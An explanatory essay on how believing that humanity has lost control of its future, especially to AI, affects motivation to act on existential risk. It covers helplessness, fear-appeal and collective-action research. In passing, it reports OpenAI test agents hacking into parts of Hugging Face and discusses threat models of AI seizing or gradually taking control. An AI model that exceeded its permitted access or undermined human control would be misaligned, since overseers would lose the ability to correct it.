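# Perceived control over humanity's future and the motivation to act on existential risk

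## What it means to believe that humanity has lost control of its future

Perceived control is a person's belief about how much outcomes depend on what they or their group do. People hold such beliefs about their health, their jobs and the future of humanity. Some think that humanity has lost control of its future, or soon will, to machines far more intelligent than people or to a non-human intelligence already on Earth.

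It is unclear how believing that humanity has lost control of its future affects a person's willingness to act against catastrophe. This matters to anyone who warns the public about such dangers, because a warning may convince people both that the danger is real and that nothing can be done about it. Hardly any researchers have tested the effect directly by inducing the belief in some people and not in others. Most of the evidence comes from related cases, such as nuclear war, climate change and religious expectation of the end of the world, so applying it to this belief requires inference.

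Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Philosophers who work on the subject put great weight on the lost potential, but most other people don't unless prompted. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, gave British participants three outcomes adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Among the 213 people in the control group who ranked these from best to worst in the expected order, only 23% thought that the step from 80% dead to 100% dead was worse than the step from nobody dead to 80% dead. The share rose to 50% in a group asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% in a group told that survivors would go on to a very long and very happy future. So a survey respondent who reads about "existential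 catastrophe" is probably picturing mass death. A world in which everyone lives but no human decides anything important hardly fits that picture, though the definition may well cover it.

### Control of what, and whose

Loss of control here means that humans can no longer steer or correct what decides their future. Official definitions are narrower. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues (2025) searched the AI literature and other safety-critical industries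 for a common, clear definition and found none.

These definitions concern control over a machine, but someone who despairs of humanity's future is usually worried about something larger. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from what people want. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway. Humanity can rely on the sunrise, for example, but does not control it. This exclusion also happens to fit fatalism, the belief that an outcome will come about whatever anyone does. A fatalist about AI thinks that people have no more control over the future than over the sunrise.

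Under this definition, people can lose control at one level while keeping it at another. Chin and colleagues use the Titanic as an example. With four flooded compartments, the crew would have lost control of those compartments but could probably still have sailed to New York. They lost the ship when a fifth flooded. Some passengers then lost their luggage and arrived late, but they survived and reached America, which was the goal they cared about most. Chin and colleagues formalize this as a yes-or-no function *f*(*g*, *s*) of a goal *g* and a system *s* for reaching it. An agent is in control of *g* if the function returns yes for some system *s* available to it. Control can therefore differ between goals, so humanity might be unable to remain the most intelligent thing on the planet but still be able to feed itself.

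Control always belongs to a particular agent. If a delivery driver steals the company's truck, the driver controls it and the company does not. Humanity is an awkward agent because it has no central authority, explicit objectives or designed decision process. Chin and colleagues therefore treat its control as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. Someone who complains that humanity has lost this capacity may mean that voters have lost it to a few companies, or that small countries have lost it to large ones. That is a different and more hopeful complaint, because people can in principle take power back from other people through ordinary politics.

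People can also overestimate or underestimate how much control exists. Chin and colleagues cite a 1996 framework by the psychologist Ellen Skinner that distinguishes objective control, subjective (or perceived) control, and the experience of exercising control. Psychologists divide perceived control into self-efficacy (the belief that one can carry out a given action), response efficacy (the belief that the action would reduce the danger) and, for groups, collective efficacy (the belief that the group can reach its goal by acting together).

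### Will lose it, has lost it, never had it

In the AI industry, the most common version of this belief is that humanity will lose control in the future. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, gave a lecture at Harvard in October 2026 on what he calls the "silent consensus" that AI will surpass human intelligence and take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people share this view because it seems inevitable to them, not because they think it good. Ball detests the view, and argued that someone who held it five or ten years ago, if told what today's systems can do, would have predicted far more joblessness than there is. This is a fair criticism of the predicted timing but a weaker one of the predicted outcome, and Ball conceded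 that the picture would change if autonomous AI companies began to beat human ones.

Others believe that humanity has already lost control. In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Rhodes (2026) describes a circular version of this claim, in which AI companies say that only the government can slow them down, the government says that the market will set the pace, and both say that they cannot stop because of a race with China. Rhodes argues against this claim, and the essay's subtitle calls the idea that we can do nothing a myth. In this version nobody took control, but some people believe that someone else has it, for example that extraterrestrials already direct human affairs.

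Another view, which Chin and colleagues attribute to Lee (2021), is that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it. Watson and Brezovec (2025) argue similarly that nobody can command a political system or a public debate from outside, and that one can only disturb it and see how it responds. Chin and colleagues reply that, under their own looser definition of control, the methods Watson and Brezovec recommend instead, such as observing a system and shaping its conditions, closely resemble control. Much of this disagreement is about what "control" means. But a person can sincerely believe that humanity never had control, and many religious people, who think that God directs history, believe something close to it.

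These beliefs leave different amounts of room for action. Someone who expects humanity to lose control can try to prevent it, but someone who thinks control is already lost can only try to regain it, which sounds harder, especially against a more intelligent opponent. The belief that humanity never had control might reassure people, since the species has come this far without it, or it might convince them that there was never any point in trying.

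None of the three is the same as thinking that catastrophe is likely. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large laboratory and who saw no outcome after superintelligence except permanent rule by a machine, with luck a benevolent one. He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying, which he feared most. We therefore cannot infer how likely he thinks extinction is from his confidence that humanity will lose control. Conversely, someone could put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war at one in two without believing that humanity has lost control, because she thinks a handful of governments could choose to prevent it by treaty next year.

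The separation is less clear if "catastrophe" covers more than death. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) grants in a footnote that an irreversible loss of control will not always end in extinction or catastrophe, but predicts that such futures would range from the dystopian to the complete marginalisation of humanity, locked in indefinitely. On the definition of existential risk given above, permanent marginalisation looks like a catastrophe if humanity's potential includes governing itself, but it may not be one if potential means long and happy lives. Researchers who want to measure the belief therefore have to ask about control and extinction in separate questions.

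### Seized, drifting away, or handed over

People also differ over how control is lost. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguishes between AI systems actively undermining human control in pursuit of their own goals and humans passively ceding it. It adds that humans could also cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems.

Humanity could lose control of its future if AI seized it, as happens in films. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities this would require, though not at levels that would enable a loss of control, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely such a loss was. In July hundreds of OpenAI's test agents hacked into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Humanity did not lose control of its future as a result, but The Straits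 Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) dates Silicon Valley's present fear of AI slipping out of control to that summer's incidents.

Humanity can gradually lose control even if no machine is hostile, a process Kulveit and colleagues named "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. Chin and colleagues describe it, at the scale of the species, as an accumulation of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational. They add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance when fake evidence made with AI overwhelms the courts. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears something similar and predicts that within five to twenty years no human will understand finance, politics or science any more (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

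Control can also pass to machines because people decide that it should, and leaders of the AI industry disagreed about this in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, reported a consensus among some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. They reason that people ought to drive less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer. Similarly, once AI can cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide begins to look irrational, perhaps even unethical. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and didn't report how many employees agree, so the article is decent evidence that the view exists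 at Anthropic but weak evidence of how common it is there. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Rivals had already begun to object. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

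Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Axios within hours, writing that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. As Castro reported in Newsweek, Amodei wants AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He rejected outright the idea of AI governing society. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called his view "mixed" on AI completing a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same products as everyone else. Axios stood by its report.

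The Straits Times pointed out that Amodei did not address his own earlier remarks. In a February interview with *The New York Times*, he had said of life-and-death decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The Straits Times also quotes his prediction from late 2024 that AI systems would be the leaders and would order humans around. That prediction sounds worse than it was, because Mills explains that it referred to AI taking the professor's place in a research group, a much smaller role than running a country.

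In Chin and colleagues' terms, Amodei would give up low-level control and keep high-level control, much as a shepherd moves the flock without steering each sheep. Altman's stated position is similar. The harder issue is whether people can give up low-level control without also losing high-level control. According to Anthropic's stock-market filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September, and each version of Claude speeds the development of the next. Each of those delegations may be sensible, but together they may still amount to a drift away from high-level human control.

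How humanity loses control probably matters a good deal for motivation. In a handover, there is a moment when people can refuse, if they notice it, whereas drift offers no such moment and nobody in particular to oppose. Some people also support a handover. Chin and colleagues mention "AI successionists", who think that humanity should let machines succeed it and so have no cause to despair if they believe that control is being lost.

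### Paralysis or mobilisation

"Motivation" covers several things, any of which can change without the others. Despair is the loss of hope that the outcome could still be good. Concern is worry about the danger, which a hopeful person can feel as strongly as a hopeless one. Policy support is approval of a measure that others would carry out, such as a law or treaty. Stated intention is what people say they will do themselves, and observed behaviour is what a researcher records them doing, such as giving money, attending events or changing jobs.

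The gaps between these can be wide. In another study, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans how strongly they felt that human extinction needs to be prevented, and the average answer was 6.0 on a seven-point scale. Participants also tended to rate funding for that work above funding for other areas of government, including education and health care, with an average of 5.4 where 4 meant equal importance. These are high ratings for concern and policy support, but the study did not ask anyone to give money, and the researchers note how little the world spends on the problem. Teslo's acquaintance shows a different kind of gap. He sounded resigned to the end of human self-rule but kept building the technology he expects to end it.

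There are two rival expectations about how this belief affects motivation to act. One is that it paralyses people. If nothing anyone does can change the outcome, effort is wasted, and a sensible person spends the remaining time on something else. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. The framework of Chin and colleagues suggests how it could fulfil itself. They count giving up at the first failed goal as a loss of control in its own right, so people who stop setting goals because they think they have lost control do lose some of it.

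The other expectation is that the belief motivates people to act. People fight hard for what they are about to lose, and someone who had assumed that competent people were in charge may act only after learning that nobody is. Public warnings about a handover make little sense unless the people issuing them expect them to prompt action. This expectation is most plausible for the belief that control *will* be lost, since there is still time to prevent it, and least plausible for the belief that control has already gone for good. Both expectations could also hold for the same person. News that control is slipping away might increase someone's support for a treaty but also persuade them that there is no point in going to a meeting about it.

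## How a person weighs a threat and the power to meet it

The idea that powerlessness makes people passive comes largely from experiments on dogs at the University of Pennsylvania in the 1960s. In *Effects of Inescapable Shock upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, Overmier and Seligman (1967) strapped dogs into a hammock and gave them electric shocks that they could neither avoid nor stop. About a day later, they moved each dog to a shuttle box, which has two compartments separated by a shoulder-high barrier. In each trial, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor and lasted until the dog jumped the barrier or the trial ran out. Eight dogs that had received 64 five-second shocks in the hammock failed to escape on 68 of their 80 trials, compared with 16 of 80 for eight dogs with no earlier shocks. Five of the eight previously shocked dogs never escaped.

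A dog new to shock typically barked, ran and jumped until it escaped. A dog from the hammock began the same way but soon went quiet and waited for the shock to end. Even if it jumped the barrier once, it often failed to do so again. Overmier and Seligman tested two simpler explanations. The dogs had probably not just got used to shock, because they did no better when the shock in the box was 40% stronger. They also had not learned a way of tensing in the hammock that later interfered with jumping, because dogs paralysed with curare during the hammock shocks failed too. The effect was short-lived, since dogs that first entered the shuttle box 48 hours after the hammock shocks escaped about as well as dogs that had never been shocked.

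Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, tested whether the pain or the lack of control did the damage. Eight dogs could stop each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Eight "yoked" dogs got shocks of the same average length, but their panels did nothing. In the shuttle box the next day, six of the yoked dogs failed at least nine of their ten trials, and none of the dogs with working panels did. The groups were small, but a difference of six to none is unlikely to be chance. In a second experiment, dogs that had learned to escape from the shuttle box *before* the inescapable shocks still escaped afterwards. They also pressed the useless panels more often while in the hammock. Seligman and Maier called this protection "immunization".

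Their explanation rests on a definition of control. Take an outcome O, such as the shock stopping, and any action R open to the animal. The animal has no control over O if

P(O | R) = P(O | not R) for every R,

so that O is equally likely whatever the animal does. Seligman and Maier proposed that the yoked dogs learned this equality, expected it to hold in the shuttle box as well, and so lost the incentive to try. They called the result learned helplessness. A fatalist about AI believes the same equality with the end of human self-rule in place of O. The fatalist usually gets the belief from an argument, though, and the dogs got theirs from 64 shocks.

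### People ask why they are helpless

Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, repeated the experiment on 96 psychology students, with a loud tone instead of shock. At first, some students could stop the tone with a button, some had a button that did nothing, and some heard no tone. All of them then used a new device that stopped the tone if they slid a knob to the correct side. Students whose button had done nothing failed on more than half of the 18 trials, compared with 13% for those with a working button and 11% for those who had heard no tone earlier. One flaw is that Hiroto did not match the amount of noise. Students whose button did nothing heard five seconds of it per trial, while those with a working button heard 1.4 seconds on average. The two groups did rate the tone as about equally unpleasant.

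Hiroto also varied what he told the students before they tried the knob. He told half that success depended on their own skill, and the other half that the experimenter controlled the solution and they were only guessing. Everyone could in fact stop the tone, but students in the guessing group prevented it from sounding only 3.2 times on average, compared with 6.1 times in the skill group. This is closer to believing that humanity has lost control than anything in the dog experiments, because the students were simply told that someone else was in control, rather than learning it through bad experience. However, the instructions had no effect on outright failures to escape, and an unpleasant noise is easier to accept than a threat to humanity's future.

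People also ask why they have no control, and Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978), in *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, revised the theory of helplessness to account for the answers. A father whose child has incurable leukemia believes that nobody could save the child, which the paper calls universal helplessness. A student who fails however hard he works believes that his classmates can pass and he can't, which the paper calls personal helplessness. Both give up, but only the student thinks less of himself.

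Two other features of the explanation affect how long the passivity lasts and how far it spreads. If the cause seems stable, the person expects to be helpless next year as well. If it seems global, the person expects to be helpless at other things too. A student who blames a bad mathematics score on an unfair test may still do well on the verbal test an hour later, but one who blames his own stupidity probably won't. Abramson and colleagues add that the loss of motivation grows with the person's certainty that nothing will work.

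Someone who believes humanity has lost control to superintelligent machines is helpless in the universal sense, and the cause looks about as stable as possible. The 1978 theory predicts that such a person will stop trying but feel no personal shame about it. Telling people "there was nothing anyone could have done" may therefore comfort them without making them more active. Whether their despair spreads to other issues, such as climate change, depends on whether they blame something specific to AI or something general, such as a permanent human inability to cooperate.

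An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. In *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* (1976), Klein, Fencil-Morse and Seligman gave students unsolvable problems and then anagrams. Depressed students who blamed their failure on the difficulty of the problems rather than their own incompetence did much better on the anagrams. The researchers concluded that failure makes people helpless only if it lowers their belief in their own competence, which would make "nobody can do this" a fairly harmless belief. But these students had blamed only the first set of problems, so they had no reason to expect trouble with the anagrams. When a campaigner asks someone who thinks AI is unstoppable to help stop it, that person is facing the same problem again, so the 1976 result gives little reason to think the belief is harmless in that case.

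### Control as the thing that is learned

Maier and Seligman reversed their theory in 2016, after decades of research on the brain. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) explain why in *From helplessness to controllability*. In rats, prolonged shock strongly activates serotonin neurons in a part of the brainstem called the dorsal raphe nucleus, which suppresses escape and increases fear. This happens even if the rat hasn't learned that it lacks control. If the rat can stop the shock by turning a wheel, circuits in its prefrontal cortex detect that it has control and quieten those neurons. Passivity is therefore the default response to prolonged adversity, and the animal must learn that it has control.

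The best evidence comes from experiments that separate having control from the brain's response to it. When researchers silenced the prefrontal cortex in rats with a working wheel, the rats turned the wheel as well as ever but later behaved as if they had never had control. When researchers activated the same region in rats with no control, they later escaped normally. The reversal also explains why the original effect wore off within days, as a temporary change in the sensitivity of neurons would but something learned usually would not.

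On the old theory, a message that control is lost might teach helplessness, but on the new one it matters more whether the listener has ever had control over something unpleasant. Control over shocks to the tail protected rats a week later against the effects of defeat by another rat, so the protection can extend to a quite different kind of trouble. If the same is true of people, someone who once won a fight over a local road might be harder to discourage about AI.

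Rat data are weak evidence for that conclusion about people. Most of the data come from male rats, and control did not protect female rats, apparently because they learned to turn the wheel using brain circuits for habit. Baratta and colleagues say it is unknown whether humans show a similar sex difference. The rats were also enduring repeated shocks, whereas a person reading about future machines has so far experienced only worry.

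### General beliefs about control

Some people expect to have little control even before anything has gone wrong. In 1966 Julian Rotter published a scale to measure what he called locus of control. People with an internal locus tend to think that what happens to them follows from what they do, while people with an external locus put it down to luck, fate or powerful others. In Hiroto's experiment, students with an external locus were slower to stop the tone than those with an internal one. Among students with the dead button, those with an internal locus had pressed it a median of 21 times, compared with 5.5 for those with an external locus.

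Rotter's scale includes a question about the world as a whole. In Georgia Tech's copy of the scale, the *Beliefs About Important Events in Our Society Questionnaire*, respondents choose between the view that in world affairs most of us are "victims of forces we can neither understand, nor control" and the view that by taking an active part "the people can control world events". Project 1947's *Appendix O* reproduces a questionnaire with the same choice, apparently from the University of Colorado's UFO study of the late 1960s. So researchers have had a rough measure of perceived control over humanity's future for sixty years.

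The full scale mixes this question with others about bosses, luck and making plans. Herbert Mirels analysed the answers in 1970 and found that beliefs about one's own life and beliefs about a citizen's influence on politics form separate groups. A surgeon may feel fully in control of her career and still think that nobody can influence world affairs. Her overall score would be fairly internal even though she is fatalistic about world affairs.

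Locus of control is also a poor guide to *why* a person feels helpless. Abramson and colleagues point out that the failing student blames himself, an internal cause, but is just as helpless. Albert Bandura had made a similar distinction in 1977. People may give up because their self-efficacy is low, or because they have a low outcome expectation, which for a recommended remedy is much the same as low response efficacy. Someone who doubts her own ability needs practice and success, which Bandura considered the strongest source of self-efficacy, ahead of watching others succeed, encouragement, and reading one's own bodily state as calm. Training won't help someone who expects her actions to have no effect, because she needs an environment that is more responsive to them.

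In 1982 Bandura took the distinction further and reached a conclusion that departs from learned helplessness. He expected people who doubt both themselves and the world's response to become apathetic. But he expected people who are sure of their own abilities and face an unresponsive world to protest or try to change their surroundings. A low outcome expectation could therefore lead to activism. That reaction is plausible when other people are the obstacle, but much less so when the obstacle is a machine that nobody could pressure.

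In *Stress, Appraisal, and Coping* (1984), Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman treat the judgement of control as one step in a longer process. In primary appraisal, a person asks what is at stake, and in secondary appraisal, what can be done about it. The names don't refer to time or importance, and the two appraisals affect each other. For example, a threat looks smaller once a remedy comes to mind. People then cope by trying to change the situation (problem-focused coping) or how they feel about it (emotion-focused coping). They tend to do more problem-focused coping when they think the situation can change, and more emotion-focused coping when they think they have to accept it.

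People usually combine problem-focused and emotion-focused coping. In a 1980 study, Folkman and Lazarus asked 100 middle-aged people about some 1,300 stressful episodes, and the participants had used both kinds in about 98% of them. A person who despairs of humanity's future might both meditate and sign a petition. Lazarus and Folkman also did not regard emotion-focused coping as a failure. If a situation really is hopeless, managing one's feelings may be the best thing left to do.

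### Protection motivation and the turn from danger to fear

Health researchers wanted to know why frightening messages persuade some people and not others. Ronald Rogers's answer, published in 1975, was protection motivation theory. In its original form the motivation to protect oneself is a product:

protection motivation = severity × probability × response efficacy

If people's motivation to act were the product of their beliefs about how severe a danger is, how likely it is and how well a remedy works, a zero for any of these would make the motivation zero. Someone who thought that no remedy worked would have no motivation at all, however terrible and certain the danger. *Protection Motivation Theory*, a Newcastle University review by Marikyan and Papagiannidis, explains that older expectancy-value theories of motivation have the same feature.

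Rogers (1985), in *Attitude Change and Information Integration in Fear Appeals*, gave 89 undergraduates descriptions of a hypothetical danger, varying how bad it was, how likely it was and how well the remedy worked. The students' intentions fitted a sum of these three factors, not a product. But a sum probably doesn't hold when the remedy is worthless, since few people would take a pill they believed did nothing, whatever the disease.

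Rogers had by then revised the theory, in 1983, to add self-efficacy and the costs and rewards of each course of action. In its usual textbook form it has two parts:

threat appraisal = severity + vulnerability − rewards of carrying on as before

coping appraisal = response efficacy + self-efficacy − costs of acting

Vulnerability is the person's own chance of harm. For a smoker, the rewards of smoking might be the pleasure of a cigarette and the company of friends who smoke. The appraisal of the threat and the appraisal of one's power to meet it add up to the motivation to protect oneself. Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, tested the combined theory on 153 student smokers, who read made-up essays about how likely and how serious the harm from smoking was, how much quitting would reduce it, and how well they could control their smoking. A more likely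 threat, a more effective remedy and higher self-efficacy each strengthened the students' intentions to quit.

Rogers allowed for an exception to the sum when people think they cannot cope. Raising the threat might then do nothing, or even weaken their intentions. Kim Witte built another theory, the extended parallel process model, around this exception. Worthington, in *Fear Appeals*, calls the model the most frequently used theory of frightening messages today. Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, argues that fear itself makes people reject a message, while their thoughts about threat and efficacy can lead them to accept it.

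In the model, a person first judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems slight, they ignore the message without considering the remedy. If it seems serious, they become afraid, and the fear prompts them to ask whether the remedy works and whether they could carry it out. As long as their sense of efficacy outweighs the threat, they think about the danger and take steps to reduce it, which is called danger control. Once the threat outweighs efficacy, they switch to fear control. According to ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, people who can do nothing to reduce a risk reduce their fear instead, by distancing themselves from the risk or denying it. This defensive avoidance makes them feel better but doesn't reduce the danger. They may also dismiss the message as manipulation.

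The model's most distinctive prediction is that, if efficacy stays the same, a growing threat will make people more active up to the critical point and less active beyond it. Meta-analyses of fear-appeal experiments have found little evidence of this decline.

### Two people with the same fear

Suppose a campaign for a treaty against building superintelligent machines invites Ruth and Omar to join. Both rate the threat from AI at 9 out of 10 for severity and 7 for probability. Both rate the rewards of staying at home at 3 and the cost of joining at 4. Both are confident they can do what the campaign asks, such as writing letters and going to meetings, so they rate their self-efficacy at 9. But Ruth thinks the campaign's approach would work and rates response efficacy at 8, while Omar thinks humanity has already lost control and rates it at 1.

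To apply Rogers's original product, we turn the ratings into fractions. Ruth scores 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504, and Omar scores 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.063. On the revised sum, Ruth scores (9 + 7 − 3) + (8 + 9 − 4) = 26, and Omar scores (9 + 7 − 3) + (1 + 9 − 4) = 19. Witte's model compares efficacy with threat. Ruth has an efficacy score of 17 and a threat score of 16, which puts her narrowly in danger control. Omar has an efficacy score of 10 and the same threat score.

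| Theory | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Learned helplessness, 1978 version | Keeps trying | Stops trying, but thinks no less of himself |
| Learned helplessness, reversed | Depends on her past experience of control | Depends on his past experience of control |
| Rotter's locus of control | Active, if internal | Passive, if external |
| Bandura's self-efficacy | Acts with confidence | Protests, or tries to change the system |
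| Lazarus and Folkman's appraisal | Mostly problem-focused coping | Mostly emotion-focused coping |
| Protection motivation, product | 0.504 | 0.063 |
| Protection motivation, sum | 26 | 19 |
| Extended parallel process model | Danger control | Fear control |

Nearly all the theories predict that Ruth will do more than Omar, but they differ on how much more. The product gives Omar an eighth of Ruth's motivation, so calling him would probably not be worth a campaigner's time. The sum gives him almost three-quarters, which would make him only slightly reluctant to join. Bandura's prediction for Omar differs from the rest because it depends on whether he thinks the obstacle is still people, such as the heads of a few AI companies, or machines that no one can influence any longer.

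The theories also disagree about what more bad news would do. Suppose an accident at an AI laboratory leads Ruth and Omar to raise their probability ratings from 7 to 9. Ruth's sum rises to 28 and Omar's to 21, and their products rise too, so both formulas predict that Ruth would become a keener campaigner. In Witte's model, the threat rises to 18 while Ruth's efficacy stays at 17, so she shifts into fear control and may stop reading about AI altogether.

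We shouldn't read too much into a one-point gap, because neither Rogers nor Witte supplied a unit for comparing fear with efficacy. If Ruth had rated her self-efficacy on a more generous scale, she would not have passed the critical point. The lack of a common unit also makes the critical point hard to test, since a researcher who sees no drop in action can always say that the participants had not reached it.

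The deepest disagreement is about whether Omar is responding badly. Witte's model treats fear control as the failure of a message, which is reasonable for smoking because quitting works and a smoker who denies it is mistaken. Lazarus and Folkman would want to know whether Omar is right. If no treaty could restrain such machines, his calm is sensible and the campaigners are misjudging the situation. Psychological theories of motivation cannot settle whether a treaty could work. Under the 1978 theory, too, Omar's belief would make him passive whether or not it is true.

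### What smoking and vaccination leave out

A smoker who quits lowers her own risk of lung cancer, whatever other smokers do. For risks like this, whether the remedy works and whether it works if one person adopts it have nearly the same answer, so one rating of response efficacy can cover both. The answers differ for a danger that no individual can avert. A treaty might be very effective while one more letter in favour of it makes almost no difference. Respondents who are asked whether "taking action" would reduce the risk from AI have to guess which of the two questions is meant.

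The models also treat threat and efficacy as separate. Maddux and Rogers could tell some smokers that cancer was likely *and* that quitting would help, because the two claims are largely independent. The belief that humanity has lost control affects both. A superintelligent machine is dangerous largely because nobody could stop it, so whatever persuades people of the danger tends to persuade them that remedies are useless. If Ruth came to share Omar's view, her rating for probability might go from 7 to 9 and her rating for response efficacy from 8 to 1. Her total for efficacy would then be 10, and her total for threat 18. The standard advice for health leaflets is to add a reassuring paragraph about what readers can do, but that may not help here, because the paragraph would contradict the rest of the message.

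People also cannot practise preventing human extinction. A smoker can manage one day without cigarettes, then a week, and each success builds self-efficacy in the way that Bandura described. If a year passes without a catastrophe, however, Ruth cannot tell whether the campaign helped or whether nothing was going to happen anyway. She can have smaller successes, such as a well-attended meeting or a vote in parliament, but we cannot learn from the smoking studies whether these make people feel more able to affect the final outcome.

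The models also largely leave out other people. Omar might still vote for a treaty that he gave one chance in ten, since voting would take almost no effort. He might also calm his fear by trusting the government, or God, to deal with machines that he cannot influence himself. Psychologists call this compensatory control. And Ruth would benefit from a treaty even if she did nothing to bring it about, whereas a smoker has to quit to get the benefits of quitting.

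Ruth's own rating is the hardest for these theories to explain. Her 8 for response efficacy rates the treaty. If a researcher asked how much her own membership would reduce the danger, she would have to give a number very close to zero. Her efficacy would then be about 9 against a threat of 16, and Witte's model would place her in fear control alongside Omar, as it would almost every campaigner against a global danger who answered honestly. If she joins anyway, she is probably counting on what the campaign's members can achieve together.

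## Collective efficacy and the decision to act with others

Bandura defines collective efficacy as a belief in the group that its members share. Ruth relies on it if she joins a campaign because of what its members can do together. Self-efficacy can't replace it, because Ruth can be confident in her own letter-writing and still doubt the campaign. Anspach and Draguljić (2024), in *Efficacy and Action*, summarise earlier research suggesting that self-efficacy mostly changes what people do about problems they see as their own. It may lead someone to stop littering or overspending without making her more active on air pollution or the national debt.

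Collective efficacy has a problem too, which the economist Mancur Olson set out in 1965. Let *B* be what a treaty would be worth to Ruth, *c* what joining would cost her, and *δ* the amount by which her joining raises the chance of a treaty. If she cares only about the result, she should join when

*δB* > *c*.

The campaign's overall chance of success does not appear in this inequality, so believing that the campaign will win gives Ruth no reason to join. That belief may even give her an excuse to stay home and enjoy the result, which Olson called free riding.

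In 2013 Martijn van Zomeren and colleagues used the term participative efficacy for the belief about *δ*, that one's own contribution makes a difference to what the group achieves. Other researchers have added identity consolidation efficacy, the belief that protest strengthens the movement, for instance by winning supporters. Someone who has given up on a treaty this decade can still believe that a march will bring in new members. Researchers use these labels loosely, and many use "group efficacy" or "political efficacy" to mean roughly the same thing as collective efficacy.

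In-Mind's *Complementing Individualism with The Social Identity Approach* contrasts Olson's view of protesters, in which each person weighs what she stands to gain and lose, with a newer view in which a sense of shared identity lets fairly powerless people think and act as a group. On the newer view, a nurse deciding whether to strike may ask what nurses ought to do rather than how much her own absence would add.

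### Identity, injustice and efficacy

The best-known theory of this kind is the social identity model of collective action, which van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears proposed in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (2008). In the model, people act together if they feel that their group has suffered an injustice, think the group can put it right, and identify with the group. Identity affects action directly and also strengthens both the sense of injustice and the belief that the group can correct it. Someone who thinks of herself as a climate activist is quicker to get angry with an oil company and to believe that a protest will work.

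To test the model, van Zomeren and colleagues combined 182 effects from earlier studies in three meta-analyses. The average correlation with collective action was about 0.38 for identity, 0.35 for injustice and 0.34 for efficacy. Psychologists call correlations of this size medium. Squaring the efficacy correlation gives 0.12, so beliefs about efficacy account for roughly an eighth of the variation in people's readiness to act. Many people may therefore doubt their group's efficacy and still act.

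Perceived efficacy and injustice predicted action better for incidental disadvantages, such as a plan to build a road through a neighbourhood, than for structural ones, such as long-standing discrimination. Group identity predicted action against both. A permanent loss of control to machines would be an extreme structural disadvantage, so whether people act against it may depend less on whether they expect to win and more on whether they belong to a group that acts.

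People can care about an issue without belonging to such a group. Landmann and Naumann (2024), in *Being Positively Moved by Climate Protest Predicts Peaceful Collective Action*, surveyed 222 people in Germany, of whom 101 had been to a demonstration by Fridays for Future, the school-strike movement that Greta Thunberg started. On a seven-point scale, the demonstrators rated themselves only slightly more environmentally friendly than the others did (5.2 against 5.0), but they identified much more strongly as activists (3.3 against 1.8). Similarly, almost everyone would presumably prefer humanity to keep control of its future, but very few people think of themselves as campaigners for it.

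Researchers dispute whether group identity or the belief that action can succeed comes first. A rival to the 2008 model, by Emma Thomas and colleagues, reverses part of the order. In it, people come to see themselves as a group because they share outrage and a belief that they can do something about it. If that is right, people must believe that a new cause with few activists can succeed before it can have much of an identity, and a belief that nothing can be done would stop the group from forming.

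The link between efficacy and action also varies with government policy. Uysal, Vestergren and colleagues (2024), in *System Change, not Climate Change*, analysed a survey of 18,746 people in 12 countries. People who thought they could do something useful for the environment had signed more petitions, given more money and joined more protests and groups. This link was stronger in countries with effective environmental policies. One explanation is that people who believe in their own influence are more likely to act if the authorities seem able and willing to respond. If so, that belief would do little to motivate people who think governments have themselves lost control. But the survey asked about actions over the previous five years, so some people may have become confident by acting.

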